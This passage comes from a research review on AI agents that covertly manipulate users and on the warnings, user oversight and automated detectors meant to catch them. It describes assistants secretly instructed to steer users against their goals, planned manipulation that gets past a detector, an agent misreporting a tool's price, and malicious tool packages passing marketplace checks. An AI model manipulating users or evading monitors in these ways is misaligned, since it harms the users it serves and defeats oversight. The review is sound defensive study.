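The researchers based the design on interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. The prototype had a permanent side panel listing every tactic with excerpts, which people found overwhelming and rarely used. They did read the tags, which appeared directly under the messages and required no clicks. The researchers therefore kept the tags, replaced the panel with the summary and made the detailed explanations optional. The final design interrupts users once and lets them decide how much more to read.

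Participants rated a statement about their topic from 0 (false) to 100 (true) before and after the conversation. Those using the ordinary chat moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those using DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a large effect for an interface change that left the underlying chatbot the same.

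DISARM also changed what people thought of the chatbot. On seven-point scales, their average trust in its good intentions was 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the control group, and their rating of how biased its advice was rose from 4.30 to 5.55. They considered it much less ethical and reliable, but their opinion of its competence fell less. Their intention to follow its advice fell by about half a standard deviation, while their trust fell by more than 0.8, so some people evidently still planned to use the advice despite thinking worse of the chatbot.

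Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, even though only the DISARM group had just learned that their source was manipulative. That group may have felt surer because they had resisted the chatbot, but the same increase in the control group suggests that discussing a topic is enough to make people more confident about it.

The experiment does not show that DISARM helps people tell manipulation from honest advice. Every conversation was manipulative, so distrusting everything the chatbot said would have worked as well as spotting the manipulation. A plain notice that the chatbot had a harmful agenda might have had much the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell which part of the interface protected people. Adding a group with an honest chatbot and occasional false labels would let them measure how often people reject good advice.

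The result also differs from Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiments, where labeling books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce an agent's influence. DISARM explained how the influence worked and its purpose, while a sponsorship label discloses only a commercial interest. The comparison is loose, because the DISARM study measured beliefs and the e-book experiments measured choices between books.

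Many people with DISARM did not resist openly. Of the 1,927 messages these participants sent, 40.5% simply continued the conversation, 28.4% disputed the chatbot's claims, and only 4.6% challenged its motives. But the analysis covered whole conversations and the notice appeared only after the third reply, so perhaps a third of these messages came before any warning. Participants who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim (r = 0.28). This may mean that arguing back protects people, or that people who are already unconvinced argue more.

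### Warnings in everyday use

HAT-Lab's participants saw their warnings for less than half an hour, and DISARM's participants had one conversation. People who use an agent every day may see the same warning hundreds of times and stop reading it, an effect known as habituation.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks while they used a browser extension that flagged concerning behaviour in their ordinary chatbot conversations. Nearly all said it had made them more aware of possible harms, and they generally found it useful and not very disruptive. The changes in their trust and behaviour were more mixed. These mixed results are more informative than the reported awareness, because people would be expected to report greater awareness after using a tool designed to raise it.

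Interviews in *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggest that habituation has already begun among people who connect tools to agents. Of the 20 participants, mostly researchers, developers and students, nine (45%) said they stopped looking closely at warnings, permission requests or details of the agent's actions after the first few uses. The paper describes these nine as having practical experience with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Only 18 participants were familiar with MCP at all, so at least half of the experienced users had stopped looking closely. Five participants also habitually let the software approve every action automatically.

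One of those who had stopped checking was a developer with a security background and more than five years' experience, who said that after a couple of checks they would "find it troublesome and just approve everything by default". In another part of the study, the same person was the only participant to identify all four malicious tool packages on a simulated marketplace. Skill at recognising threats helps little once a user has stopped checking, and even skilled users have good reason to stop when an agent calls dozens of tools within minutes.

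The marketplace exercise also showed how little attention people paid to security before a tool was running. Participants chose packages for a travel-planning agent from a list of 13, without knowing that four were malicious, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one of the four. Picking three packages at random would have the same result about 71% of the time. (They were not really choosing at random, since some packages had nothing to do with travel.)

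Signs of approval can lower people's guard too. At least 14 of the 20 said that professional-looking features such as star ratings and verified icons increased their trust and made them less watchful. To test how reliable such signs are, Song and colleagues submitted a package with a simulated malicious function to three real marketplaces and disclosed its purpose in the documentation. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". The package did nothing harmful, so the label was not strictly false, but buyers who saw only the label would not have had the questions that the documentation would raise.

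An agent can also show its work in a form that its user can't follow. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied 31 people who had never used an agent, without any attempt to manipulate them. They tried two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, and each person did two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

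Some participants could not oversee the agent because it used tools they did not know. Several expected it to make slides in a presentation program, but it wrote code instead. One was surprised to see slides in HTML, the language of web pages, and another felt left out of the process. A user who can't read HTML can judge the finished slides but has no practical way to tell whether a line of the code does something besides make them.

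Activity logs were little help because the important steps were buried in long, uniform text. Some participants wanted to see only the final result, while others wanted progress updates so they could supervise. A single log will therefore be too long for some users and too vague for others.

People even missed failures that no one had tried to hide. Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator then often froze without displaying an error message, and many users did not realise anything had gone wrong. Some blamed the website, their computer's settings or themselves. If users can miss a complete halt, they are likely to miss one altered figure in a successful task. Shome and colleagues observed complete beginners and did not measure how well they supervised. Experience might reduce some of these problems, but it also led the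 participants in *Beyond the Protocol* to stop reading their warnings.

### Finding the manipulation automatically

A warning that appears only when needed would reduce this fatigue, but it requires software that can detect when to show it. DISARM avoided this requirement by taking its labels from the chatbot's own private plan, which an attacker would not provide.

The DISARM researchers tried labelling replies without the plan. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model given the same job scored at most 0.11 against the human labels, and the researchers abandoned it. Part of the difficulty is that even people who study manipulation disagree about which tactic a sentence contains.

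Deciding whether a whole conversation is manipulative may be easier than naming the tactic in each reply. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models play both users and assistants in conversations about eight kinds of decision, from choosing lunch to investing savings. About one assistant in five had secret instructions to steer the user towards a choice that contradicted the user's goals. A detector, also a language model, summarised what each speaker seemed to intend, then used that summary to judge the conversation.

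When the detector had to answer yes or no, it missed 73% of the manipulative conversations. The researchers then asked it for a score from 0 to 10 and counted anything above a low threshold as manipulation, which cut the misses to 20%. Adding up the results for all eight kinds of decision shows the price of that improvement:

| Detector's answer | Manipulation caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
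| Yes or no | 395 of 1,472 (27%) | 15 of 6,520 (0.2%) | 2.2 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 1,177 of 1,472 (80%) | 129 of 6,520 (2.0%) | 2.9 |

False alarms rose almost ninefold but remained rare. Because d′ also increased, the scores seem to have made the detector better at telling manipulative conversations from honest ones, as well as more willing to raise an alarm. Nearly half of the false alarms came from ethical dilemmas, where the detector flagged 60 of 815 honest conversations (7.4%). For example, advice about reporting an employer has to discuss fear and loyalty, which a manipulator would also discuss.

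The results are probably optimistic, because Pi and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on these same conversations, and such a threshold usually does worse on new ones. The simulated users and assistants may also have been easier to interpret than real ones. The most successful manipulators were also harder to detect. When the malicious assistant could plan its strategy first, simulated users in the longer conversations accepted its final recommendation 36% of the time, versus 6% without a plan, but its replies received lower manipulation scores.

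This kind of detector also has access only to the conversation. TripAgent's reply contains a wrong price but no flattery, fear or pressure, so a detector would need the tool results to catch it. Software with those results could compare the $24 the tool returned with the $34 on the screen, without judging anyone's intentions. It would still raise some false alarms, for instance when an agent legitimately added a booking fee or converted a currency, and it would miss the attack if the tool itself returned the false fare.

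### When most alarms are false

Manipulation was far more common in the simulation than it is likely to be for most users. Suppose instead that one task in 200 is manipulated, and that a detector catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of clean tasks. That false alarm rate is higher than the simulation's average but lower than its rate for ethical dilemmas.

Out of 10,000 tasks, 50 are manipulated and the detector catches 40. The other 9,950 are clean, and 5% of them, about 498, also set off an alarm. Only 40 of the 538 alarms are real, or about 7%. In general:

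share of alarms that are real = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of tasks that are manipulated, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. The next table applies the formula to other cases, again per 10,000 tasks. The last row uses the rates of the simulation's yes-or-no detector.

| Tasks manipulated | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
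|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 2% | 1,600 | 160 | 91% |
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 27% | 0.23% | 13 | 23 | 37% |

The first two rows describe the same detector, whose alarms are nearly always right when a fifth of tasks are manipulated and usually wrong when manipulation is rare. The stricter detector in the last row is more often right when it raises an alarm, but it misses 37 of the 50 manipulated tasks.

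With a 5% false alarm rate, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would get about one false alarm a day and a real one roughly every 12 days. Before the first real alarm, the user will probably have dismissed about a dozen false ones. HAT-Lab's participants saw only justified alerts and still noticed only a quarter of the attacks. This detector caught 40 of 50 attacks, and if its users did as well as HAT-Lab's participants, they would notice about 10 of those 40.

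Faster checks would make these false alarms easier to tolerate. If each check takes five minutes, the user spends about an hour on false alarms for every real alarm, and will sensibly stop checking. If the alert shows the fare the tool returned beside the one the agent reported, and comparing them takes 10 seconds, the same false alarms take about two minutes.
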